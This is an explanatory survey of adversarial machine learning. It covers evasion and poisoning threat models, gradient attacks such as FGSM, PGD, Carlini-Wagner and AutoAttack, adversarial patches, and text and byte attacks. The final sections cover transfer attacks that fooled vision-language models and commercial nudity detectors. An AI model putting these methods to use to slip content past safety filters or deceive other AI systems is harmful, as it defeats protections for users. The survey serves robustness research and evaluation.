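# Adversarial attacks on deployed classifiers, and the evidence for detection and adversarial training

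## What does a classifier assume about its inputs, and how does an attacker break the assumption?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail, a malware scanner sorts files into harmful and harmless, and an image classifier may choose among a thousand kinds of object. Developers usually build a classifier by collecting labelled examples and running a training algorithm, which adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs match most of the labels. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a classifier fail, through either the inputs it receives in use or the examples it learns from. The study of these attacks and of defences against them is called adversarial machine learning. Much of the early work, in the early 2000s, concerned spam filters. Since about 2014, most of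 it has concerned neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition.

### What test accuracy measures

Before release, developers test the trained model on labelled examples kept out of training. The share it labels correctly is its test accuracy. Suppose a classifier mislabels 100 of 10,000 test images. If next year's images come from the same source, its error rate on them should be 1%, give or take about 0.2 percentage points.

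The standard statistical assumption is that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example, whether in training, testing or use, is a separate draw from one fixed probability distribution over inputs and labels. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses the term stationarity for the part of this assumption that concerns future data. The assumption is useful in practice because it turns a problem about unseen data into one of minimising a sum over the training set.

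The quantity that a test set estimates is the classifier's risk, meaning its average loss over the distribution $D$:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ is an input, $y$ is its true label, and the loss $\ell$ is a number for how bad the output is. With the simplest loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The risk is an average, and Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) stress in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a model with a low average can still do arbitrarily badly on any given input.

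Data distributions can also shift without an attacker, as when a hospital replaces its scanner or a shop's customers change with the season. Mądry and Kolter, in their 2018 tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, describe this as a limitation of the whole framework, since people use a model on different data from the data they trained it on. The usual remedy is to retrain on fresh examples, which works tolerably well when the drift has nothing to do with the classifier. But spammers change their messages because of what the filter blocks, so each repair to the filter leads to further changes. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), observed that methods for tracking drift let the data change over time, but not as a function of the classifier itself.

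An attacker can gain a lot just by choosing which inputs to submit. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of random inputs and an attacker tries 100 independent ones. The chance that the classifier gets all of them right is $0.99^{100}$, about 37%, so the chance of at least one error is 63%. With 300 tries it is 95%. If the error rate falls a hundredfold, to 0.01%, the attacker needs 10,000 tries for the same 63% chance, but a script can easily make that many. If the attacker can test inputs in private and submit only the failures, the deployed classifier will be wrong about everything they send, even though each input came from the distribution on which it scored 99%.

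Real attempts are rarely independent. Fifty variants of one message may all fail for the same reason, and then the 63% figure overstates the attacker's chance of success. But an attacker who learns something from each refusal, or who can inspect the model, does far better than chance.

### Risk when the attacker moves last

An attacker who alters inputs, and does not merely pick among them, calls for a different average. Adversarial risk is the average of the worst loss within reach of each input:

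$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in N_\varepsilon(x)} \ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

The set $N_\varepsilon(x)$ holds every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The formula gives the adversarial risk, which is the average loss over many randomly drawn inputs when an attacker who knows the classifier replaces each one with the input within the budget that causes the highest loss. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) states explicitly that the attacker chooses after seeing both the model and the test point. Because the attacker may leave the input unchanged, adversarial risk is never smaller than ordinary risk, and the two are equal when the budget is zero.

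A classifier that makes no errors on ordinary inputs can still fail when an attacker alters them. Suppose a spam filter gives each message a score and blocks everything above 0.58. Legitimate mail is spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and spam between 0.6 and 1, so the filter makes no errors on unaltered mail. If spammers can lower a score by up to 0.05 with harmless-looking edits, the 7.5% of spam that originally scored below 0.63 can get through. A threshold of 0.5 would have stopped all of it, but the developer could not have learned this from an ordinary test set, because both thresholds classify unaltered mail perfectly.

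An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that the classifier mislabels it, while its true class stays the same. Researchers limit the alteration to a budget, $\varepsilon$, because they need to know the true class. Uesato and colleagues explain that one might prefer to bound the loss over all possible inputs, but this would mean searching an astronomically large space and already knowing the correct label everywhere in it. Close to a labelled input, the correct label is known, provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The budget is therefore as much a convenience for researchers as a description of attackers, and a spammer need not stay within it. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) reviews several other formal definitions, including one in which the adversary shifts the whole distribution of inputs instead of moving single points.

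Experimenters usually report accuracies instead of risks. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack within the budget. Clean accuracy is easy to measure, but robust accuracy depends on a maximum over all allowed perturbations, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. Researchers therefore run a particular attack and count the inputs the classifier still labels correctly. Uesato and colleagues point out that any attack gives only a lower bound on adversarial risk, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure and can greatly overstate it if the attack is weak.

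### The threat model

A classifier can be robust only against an attacker with specified aims and means, which are set out in a threat model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

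The two main families of attack differ in when they occur. An evasion attack manipulates the inputs to a deployed classifier without changing the classifier itself. A poisoning attack corrupts the classifier during development through its training data. Some poisoning attacks plant a backdoor, a rule that makes the classifier err only when a chosen trigger is present. NIST also classifies direct tampering with a model's parameters as poisoning.

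The taxonomy's division of attackers' goals comes from computer security. Attackers may want to make a system unusable (an availability breakdown), force wrong outputs that suit them (an integrity violation), or extract private information, for instance about the training data. Evasion is an integrity violation, and the attacker may accept any error or need a particular one. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first decade, calls these error-generic and error-specific evasion. The distinction disappears for a filter with two classes, but for a road-sign classifier it matters a good deal whether a stop sign is mistaken for a speed limit sign or for just any other sign.

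Attackers vary in how much they know about the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and, in NIST's usage, also knows the training data and any defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker has none of this and can at most submit inputs and read the answers. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters. Few real attackers have white-box access, but Vassilev and colleagues justify studying it as a test against the worst case. Barreno and colleagues had earlier assumed, as standard security practice, that the learning algorithm is common knowledge, and doubted that trying to keep the training set secret helps much.

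Threat models for different applications differ most in the changes they let the attacker make. NIST lists six capabilities: control of the training data, the model, the test inputs and the source code, the ability to query the model, and a limit on whether the attacker can set the labels of poisoned examples. When the attacker controls test inputs, the limit on changes needs a measure of distance that suits the material. For images, this is often the largest change to any single pixel. Uesato and colleagues allowed 8 brightness steps on a scale of 0 to 255 when they tested classifiers of small photographs. Pixel-like distances make no sense for a file or an email, where the attacker can add content freely but must keep the part that serves the attack, such as a sales pitch or malicious code.

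### How the field began

Researchers studied these attacks on spam filters before they studied them on images. In January 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed that one learned spam filter could find the words that defeat another. The same year Dalvi and colleagues modeled the contest as a game in which the spammer gains something from each spam that gets through and loses something with each change to a message. Their filter was naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that adds up the evidence from each word and was then the usual choice for spam filtering. On a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, it missed 94 of the spam messages. When they gave the spammer full knowledge of the filter and enough budget to add 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481.

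Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipated the spammer's best move, and it missed only 93 spam messages. The result depends on the generous assumption that each side knows the other's costs and the filter's designer knows exactly how the spammer will respond. When they ran the game for many rounds, it never settled, and the filter's performance swung between two levels. Words that marked a message as innocent in one round became common in spam and stopped being useful to spammers. Spammers then dropped them, and the words became signs of an innocent message again.

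Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that spammers do not have perfect knowledge of a filter. The spammers in their simulation could only send messages to a test account and see which ones arrived. They trained two filters on 500,000 hand-labelled messages from Hotmail users, then used an algorithm to search for the fewest word changes that would get a spam message through. Against the naive Bayes filter, using the 1,000 most common English words, the median was 34 word changes and about 25,000 test messages. Against a maximum entropy filter, it was 12 changes and about 10,000 messages. These figures exclude the runs that could not start because changing words in the body never changed the filter's decision, which were 16% for the first filter and 28% for the second. Lowd and Meek showed that keeping a filter secret does little more than delay an attacker, at least when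 the filter simply adds up weighted words. Their simulation did not cover how long an attacker could send test messages before being noticed.

Barreno and colleagues published the first broad taxonomy of attacks in 2006, using a network intrusion detector as their main example. They sorted attacks by whether they alter training or only probe the trained system, whether they target one specific input or any input that works, and whether they let intrusions through or cause so many errors that the operators switch the system off. The first distinction survives in the modern split between poisoning and evasion. They also warned that letting a system keep learning in use, the natural way to handle drift, gives an attacker a chance to steer what it learns.

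Until 2013, linear models were the best-understood targets. That year, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked classifiers with curved decision boundaries as well. Their attack followed the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the classifier's score fastest. They tested it on detectors that identify malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. The attack could only add keywords, because removing one may break the file. A linear detector, set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. An attacker without the model did nearly as well by training a substitute model on 100 sample files labelled by the target.

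In that experiment, neural networks at first looked much harder to evade than the other detectors, but only because the attack's search was failing. The network's score was almost flat around most malicious files, so the gradient gave the search no useful direction and it stalled at the start. Once Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, the attack evaded the networks too.

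Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made the subject famous with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They coined the term "adversarial examples" and found them for every image they tried, on every network they studied, using changes that people could hardly see. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of research, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) complain that many later authors treated the 2013 paper as the start of the field. The paper did add a comparison between chosen changes and random noise. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, chosen changes with a typical size of 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Accuracy was still 51% under random noise about sixteen times as large, which left the digits barely legible.

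Accuracy on random inputs therefore tells us very little about accuracy on inputs an attacker chooses. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image will rarely hit, and a test set is a random sample. Examples made for one digit classifier also fooled others between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on the pair, and a fair share fooled networks trained on entirely different images of digits.

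## How is a misleading input computed when the attacker has the model?

An attacker with white-box access can compute adversarial examples using the gradient, which developers also use to train classifiers. During training, the algorithm calculates how fast the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then adjusts every parameter a little to lower the loss. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and instead calculates how fast the loss would change with each number in the input. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, so the gradient with respect to the input also has 3,072 entries. A large positive entry means that brightening that colour in that pixel would raise the loss quickly.

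Computing the whole list takes one forward pass through the network, which produces the output, and one backward pass, which uses the chain rule of calculus to trace the loss back to the input. Testing the input values one at a time would take 3,072 forward passes.

The usual loss is cross-entropy. A neural network's last layer gives each class a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, so it is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls toward 0.

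### Distances and budgets

Most experiments on images set the perturbation budget in one of three distances, after rescaling pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1.

The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets every colour value change by up to 8 brightness steps, so a value of 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. All 3,072 values may change at once. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, regardless of how much each changes.

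The usual budget depends on the images. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, researchers usually allow 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change every value by 2.3 steps or a single value by 127. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the common L-infinity budget is 4/255. For the handwritten digits of MNIST it is 0.3, which would be a huge change to a photograph but leaves digits readable because their pixels are nearly all black or white.

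Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, say that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly. For instance, shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel produces a large change by all three measures, but nobody would notice it.

### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose the attacker adds a small change $\eta$ to the input $x$. If the loss $J$ behaved like a straight line near $x$, it would rise by

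$$J(x+\eta)-J(x)\;\approx\;\sum_i g_i\,\eta_i,\qquad g=\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y$ for the true label. With an L-infinity budget, each $\eta_i$ can take any value between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, whatever the others do. The attacker can therefore maximise the sum term by term, by moving every input the full distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

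$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

A linear classifier shows how much the signs of the changes matter. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the label depends on whether the score is above zero. With a budget of 8/255, changing one input can shift the score by about 0.00031. If the attacker chooses each sign according to its weight, all the shifts point the same way and add up to 0.96, which is enough to take an image's score from 0.5 to −0.46 and flip its label. If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the total is typically about 0.017, because a sum of $n$ random signs grows only like $\sqrt{n}$. Random signs would flip the same label only if their total were 29 times its typical size, which in practice never happens.

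For the same classifier, the size of the change an attacker needs also depends on which of the three distances is used to measure it. To remove a margin of 0.5, the attacker must move every value by just over 4 brightness steps, or make a change with an L2 length of 0.90. If only a few values may change, the attacker must change more than 50 of them, even when each goes from one end of the scale to the other, because no single value can move the score by more than 0.01.

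For a linear model, FGSM finds the most damaging change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25. For a neural network, the linear calculation is only an approximation, but a network trained on all ten digits still mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images at the same budget.

FGSM is fast because it needs only one gradient per image, but it is much weaker when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. In this targeted version, the attacker computes the loss for the desired label and steps in the direction that lowers it. Carlini and Wagner tried this with randomly chosen target labels and let the budget grow as large as necessary. A single step succeeded on 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images, while many small steps succeeded on at least 99% of images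 in each dataset. The straight-line assumption may be part of the reason, since *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks bend more along the FGSM direction than along random ones.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard white-box attack:

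$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $S$ is the set of allowed changes, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which replaces any point outside the budget with the nearest point inside it. In L-infinity, this means clipping. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and $\alpha$ is 2. After four upward steps the value is 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. Later steps can still lower it. A second clip keeps every value between 0 and 255. In L2, the attacker steps along the gradient itself instead of its signs, and if the total change is longer than $\varepsilon$, the projection shrinks it to that length. The method is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.

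PGD can stop at a local maximum of the loss, so attackers often start it from several random points within the budget and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of ten images. The runs ended far apart but at very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that a few isolated, much higher maxima might exist. The conjecture has held up less well for PGD in ordinary use, where a poor choice of step size or loss can make the attack fail badly.

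The method carries over to newer models with little change. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, a worked example for developers, attacks PaliGemma 2, an open model that answers questions about images. Shown a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go, the model answers "stop". The attacker can change only the picture, not the question, and uses the difference between the logits for "go" and "stop" as the loss. After 4 steps, the logit for "stop" was still higher, at 13.1 to 11.8. After 8 steps, "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after 20 by 13.7 to 5.6. The same procedure also made the model answer "eject", which a developer expecting one of two answers might not have planned for.

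### The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD do as much damage as they can within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner instead looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label $t$. Stated directly, the problem is too hard for standard optimisers, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no useful slope. They replaced the label with a function of the logits $Z$ and minimised a sum:

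$$\min_\delta\;\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

With $\kappa$ set to 0, $f$ is the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the target's score, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. A larger $\kappa$ makes the optimiser continue until the target's score is higher by $\kappa$, which produces an example that the network mislabels with high confidence.

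The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the optimiser leaves the image unchanged, and if it is too large, the image crosses the boundary with a bigger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner ran a binary search for the smallest $c$ that works, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps at each value. They wrote each pixel value as $\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)$ and searched over $w$, which keeps every value in the valid range, between 0 and 1, without clipping. They then rounded every pixel to a whole brightness step. Their changes were so small that rounding sometimes undid the attack, in which case they repaired it by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

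The choice of $f$ affects the size of the change the attack finds. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues minimised the size of the change using cross-entropy as $f$. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison of seven functions, cross-entropy led to changes about a quarter larger on average than the function above. The slope of cross-entropy was around one millionth near the original image and around one half near the adversarial example, so no single value of $c$ suited the whole path between them.

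Carlini and Wagner's attack needed separate versions for the L-infinity and L0 distances. The L-infinity distance depends only on the largest change, so plain gradient descent shrinks one value while another grows, and oscillates between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by a tenth each time the attack succeeded. The L0 distance, which counts changed pixels, has no gradient, so they ran the L2 attack, found the pixel whose change contributed least, fixed it at its original value, and repeated this until the attack failed. *σ-zero* (2024) replaces the pixel count with a smooth approximation and applies gradient descent to that.

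The table gives the average size of the changes that Carlini and Wagner needed to produce a randomly chosen wrong label. The networks had no defences, and each attack succeeded on every image.

| Images | L2 | L-infinity | L0 (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.76 | 0.16 | 16 of 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.013 | 13 of 1,024 |
| ImageNet | 0.96 | 0.006 | 410 of 89,401 |

On ImageNet, the L-infinity figure is about one and a half brightness steps. The attack took 10 to 100 times as long as most earlier attacks, but never more than a few minutes per image.

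*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides gradient attacks into the same two families, fixed-budget and minimum-norm. A minimum-norm attack is useful for estimating how far an image is from the nearest error. Running it once over a test set also gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget, since an image counts as robust at any budget smaller than the change the attack needed to cause an error. A fixed-budget attack like PGD usually takes less computation when only one budget matters.

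### AutoAttack

Anyone using PGD must choose a step size, a loss and the number of restarts, and a bad choice makes a classifier look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove those choices.

The core of AutoAttack is Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets its own step size. The first step is $2\varepsilon$, large enough to cross the full width of the allowed range. In a run of 100 steps, the algorithm checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved then. After each halving, the search restarts from the best point found so far and refines it with smaller steps.

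The user does not need to tune the step size, because the first step scales with the budget and later cuts depend on how the search is going. Croce and Hein fixed the method's constants, such as the 75%, once for all datasets and models, and the user sets only the number of steps.

They also replaced the loss. When a network gives the true class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. A network can get into this state just by having large logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 never changes a label, but it can disable the attack. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) is immune to this:

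$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z$ denotes the logits, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third largest. Multiplying every logit by 100 scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so its value doesn't change. On one published CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.3%, robust accuracy was 79.7% under APGD with cross-entropy, but 41.2% with a targeted form of DLR.

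The automatic step size strengthens the attack less than the new loss, DLR, does. With cross-entropy loss, the most reliable version of PGD with a hand-set step size left robust accuracy at 54.8%, averaged over 43 models, and APGD left it at 54.0%. APGD with DLR lowered it to 48.5%.

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image:

- APGD with cross-entropy, for any wrong label.
- APGD with the targeted form of DLR, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
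- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, aimed at the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, which changes the image at random, keeps the changes that help, and uses no gradients. It gets 5,000 tries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On another CIFAR-10 defence, with a clean accuracy of 79.3%, the four attacks run separately left robust accuracies of 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4%. The third, FAB, did not lower accuracy at all, and the fourth, which uses no gradients, lowered it most. Together the attacks left 18.5%, less than any single attack did, because they succeeded on different images.

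Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, and researchers now use it to rank defences, but they don't always run it the same way. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes an evaluation that left out FAB because it posed no threat to the models tested. To save computation, the evaluation also cut the steps from 100 to 40 and used only a quarter of the test images. Results also depend on the software. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks and scored each by how close it came, across budgets, to the best result from all of them. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another.

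*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) presents a white-box ensemble that is faster and more effective than AutoAttack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes criticism that AutoAttack's changes to an image can be large enough to detect easily and that its results depend on image resolution.

### One change for many images

All the attacks so far compute a separate change for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single change $v$ that would alter the label of most images. Their algorithm starts with $v=0$ and goes through a set of sample images repeatedly until $v$ changes the labels of a large enough share of them. Whenever adding $v$ doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that pushes that image across a decision boundary,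 adds that change to $v$, and projects $v$ back into the budget.

The attack used 10,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 10 brightness steps, which *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes as a popular choice for such attacks. On 50,000 new images, the computed changes altered between 78% and 94% of the labels, depending on which of six networks was attacked. Even 500 images, fewer than one per class, were enough to compute a change that altered more than 30% of the labels on one network. These figures include changed labels on images the network had already misclassified, so they do not translate directly into robust accuracy. The practical advantage is that the attacker does all the computation in advance and then only has to add the same change, $v$, to each new image.

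An adversarial patch is also universal, but it covers a small area and may look like anything at all. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), who introduced it in *Adversarial Patch*, chose the patch $p$ that maximises an average:

$$\hat p=\arg\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[\log \Pr\big(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat y$ is the label the attacker wants, and $A$ is the operation that pastes the patch into image $x$ at location $l$ after a rotation or rescaling $t$. At each step the attacker draws random images, locations and transformations, and updates the patch's pixels by following the gradient. Brown and colleagues trained one patch against five ImageNet classifiers at once. In a demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a table as "banana" with 97% confidence, but when a printed sticker was placed on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. A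 picture of a real toaster, pasted in at the same sizes, was much less effective.

The averaging makes a patch usable outside the computer, for instance as a sticker on a road sign. NVIDIA also optimised a patch for one fixed position in the traffic-light picture, and found that it would need pixel-perfect placement to work.

### Text and bytes

A gradient measures how a classifier's output changes when its input changes by a small amount, such as when a pixel becomes slightly brighter. A letter can't change by a small amount, because a text classifier represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position for that character. An attacker can change the character only by moving the 1 to another position.

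Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, showed that gradients still help when the input is text. They estimated the effect of replacing character $a$ with character $b$ by taking the slope of the loss with respect to $b$ minus the slope with respect to $a$. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every possible swap. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible swaps, and testing them directly would take a forward pass for each. They combined several swaps by keeping the ten most promising versions of the text at each stage and recomputing the gradient for each version.

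The target classifier sorted news items into four topics. When the attack could change up to 10% of the characters, it caused the classifier to mislabel more than 90% of texts, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong topic. Changing "mood" to "mooP" switched one item's label from world news to science and technology. People sorted the altered texts with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for the originals.

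Swapping whole words is harder, because a new word often changes what the text means. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review would flip both the classifier's output and the true label. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. Under those rules, one or two swaps fooled a review classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly.

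These estimates are rough because they use the gradient at one point to predict the effect of a large change. Newer attacks therefore use the gradient only to choose candidates. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) details one such attack on language models, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. The attacker ranks possible replacements for each token (a word or piece of a word) by gradient, samples swaps from the top of each list, runs the model on each resulting text, and keeps the text with the best actual loss.

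Files pose the same problem. A byte can take 256 values, but adjacent values can have unrelated meanings, as 65 ("A") and 66 ("B") do in text, and changing the wrong byte can stop a program from running. The attacker therefore needs a list of bytes that are safe to change before ranking any substitutions. This restriction did not prevent a byte-level attack on Gmail's file classifier.

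## How do attackers manage without the model, and can the service notice them?

Most companies keep their models on their own servers, where users can only send inputs and read the answers. An attacker with only this access cannot compute the gradient that FGSM and PGD need. In a transfer attack, they compute a gradient on a different model and hope that the altered input also fools the target. In a query attack, they send the target many slightly different inputs and use the answers to work out which changes help. A transfer attack may need no contact with the target before the final attempt, so the operator has nothing to notice beforehand. A query attack usually takes hundreds or thousands of similar inputs, which the operator may notice.

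### Attacking a stand-in

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on a substitute model, called a surrogate. The example transfers when the surrogate and the target respond to the same changes in the input, and they need not agree very closely. The earlier linear classifier has 3,072 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker with full knowledge can shift its score by 0.96 at a budget of 8/255. If the attacker has only a surrogate whose weights match the target's in sign for 60% of the inputs, the attack pushes the target's score the right way on those inputs and the wrong way on the other 40%. The net shift is a fifth as large, about 0.19, which is still 11 times the typical effect of random signs.

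Attacking several surrogates at once helps because their differences from the target partly cancel out. Suppose the attacker has five surrogates, each agreeing with the target on 60% of the signs independently of the others, and follows the majority for each input. The majority is right 68% of the time, and the shift rises to 0.35. That is enough to change the label of an image with a score of 0.3, which an attack made on one surrogate would not do. Developers often train real surrogates on similar data, so the surrogates are not independent and each extra one adds less than in this example.

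An attacker without a suitable surrogate can train one on the target's own answers. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017) to attack image classifiers run by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues summarise how such an attacker builds a training set in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). The attacker moves each image a short step in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss, asks the target to label the result, and trains the surrogate on the new labels. The new images closely resemble the old ones, so the operator may notice the attack. A detector called SEAT can force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model.

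Attackers often no longer have to train anything, because they can download large image models. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used only public surrogates to attack vision-language models, the chatbots that answer questions about pictures. Their surrogates were several versions of CLIP, a model that turns a picture or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that pictures and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The attack looks for an image close to the original $x_0$ whose embeddings resemble those of a target $t$:

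$$x'=\arg\max_{x}\sum_{f\in E}\mathrm{Sim}\big(f(x),f(t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $E$ is the set of surrogates, and $\mathrm{Sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The researchers ran PGD for 15,000 steps, usually with a budget of 8/255, and randomly transformed the image during the search so that the result would not depend on one exact rendering. They added nothing new to the method, which dates from 2016, because they wanted a lower bound on what attackers can do.

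In one test, they moved eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing and the state funeral of Shinzo Abe, towards the text "fake news". They asked each model five times whether the event was real. In another test, they moved photographs of ten celebrities each towards the other nine, which gave 90 altered pictures, and asked who was shown.

| Model | Real event called fake | True person not named | Chosen person named |
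|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 84.4% | 22.2% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | declines to name people | declines to name people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | declines to name people | declines to name people |

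As with white-box attacks, causing any misclassification was much easier than causing a particular one. The attack also worked on narrower classifiers. Zhang and colleagues altered ten explicit photographs to resemble dolls and teddy bears. Two commercial nudity detectors had flagged all the originals with high confidence, but rated the altered versions neutral.

These rates come from pictures and targets that the researchers chose by hand, and some choices work better than others. Prominent writing in a picture makes the attack harder, probably because the models read text well. For photographs of medicine boxes, the researchers had to raise the budget to 32/255. Even at 8/255, the changes can be visible in high-resolution images. But a real attacker can try several versions on a private account and publish only one that works. Zhang and colleagues also note that pictures meant to make a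 model break its rules transfer unreliably, while pictures meant to be mistaken for something else transfer well. They say this is because different models share low-level visual representations.

### Learning from the target's answers

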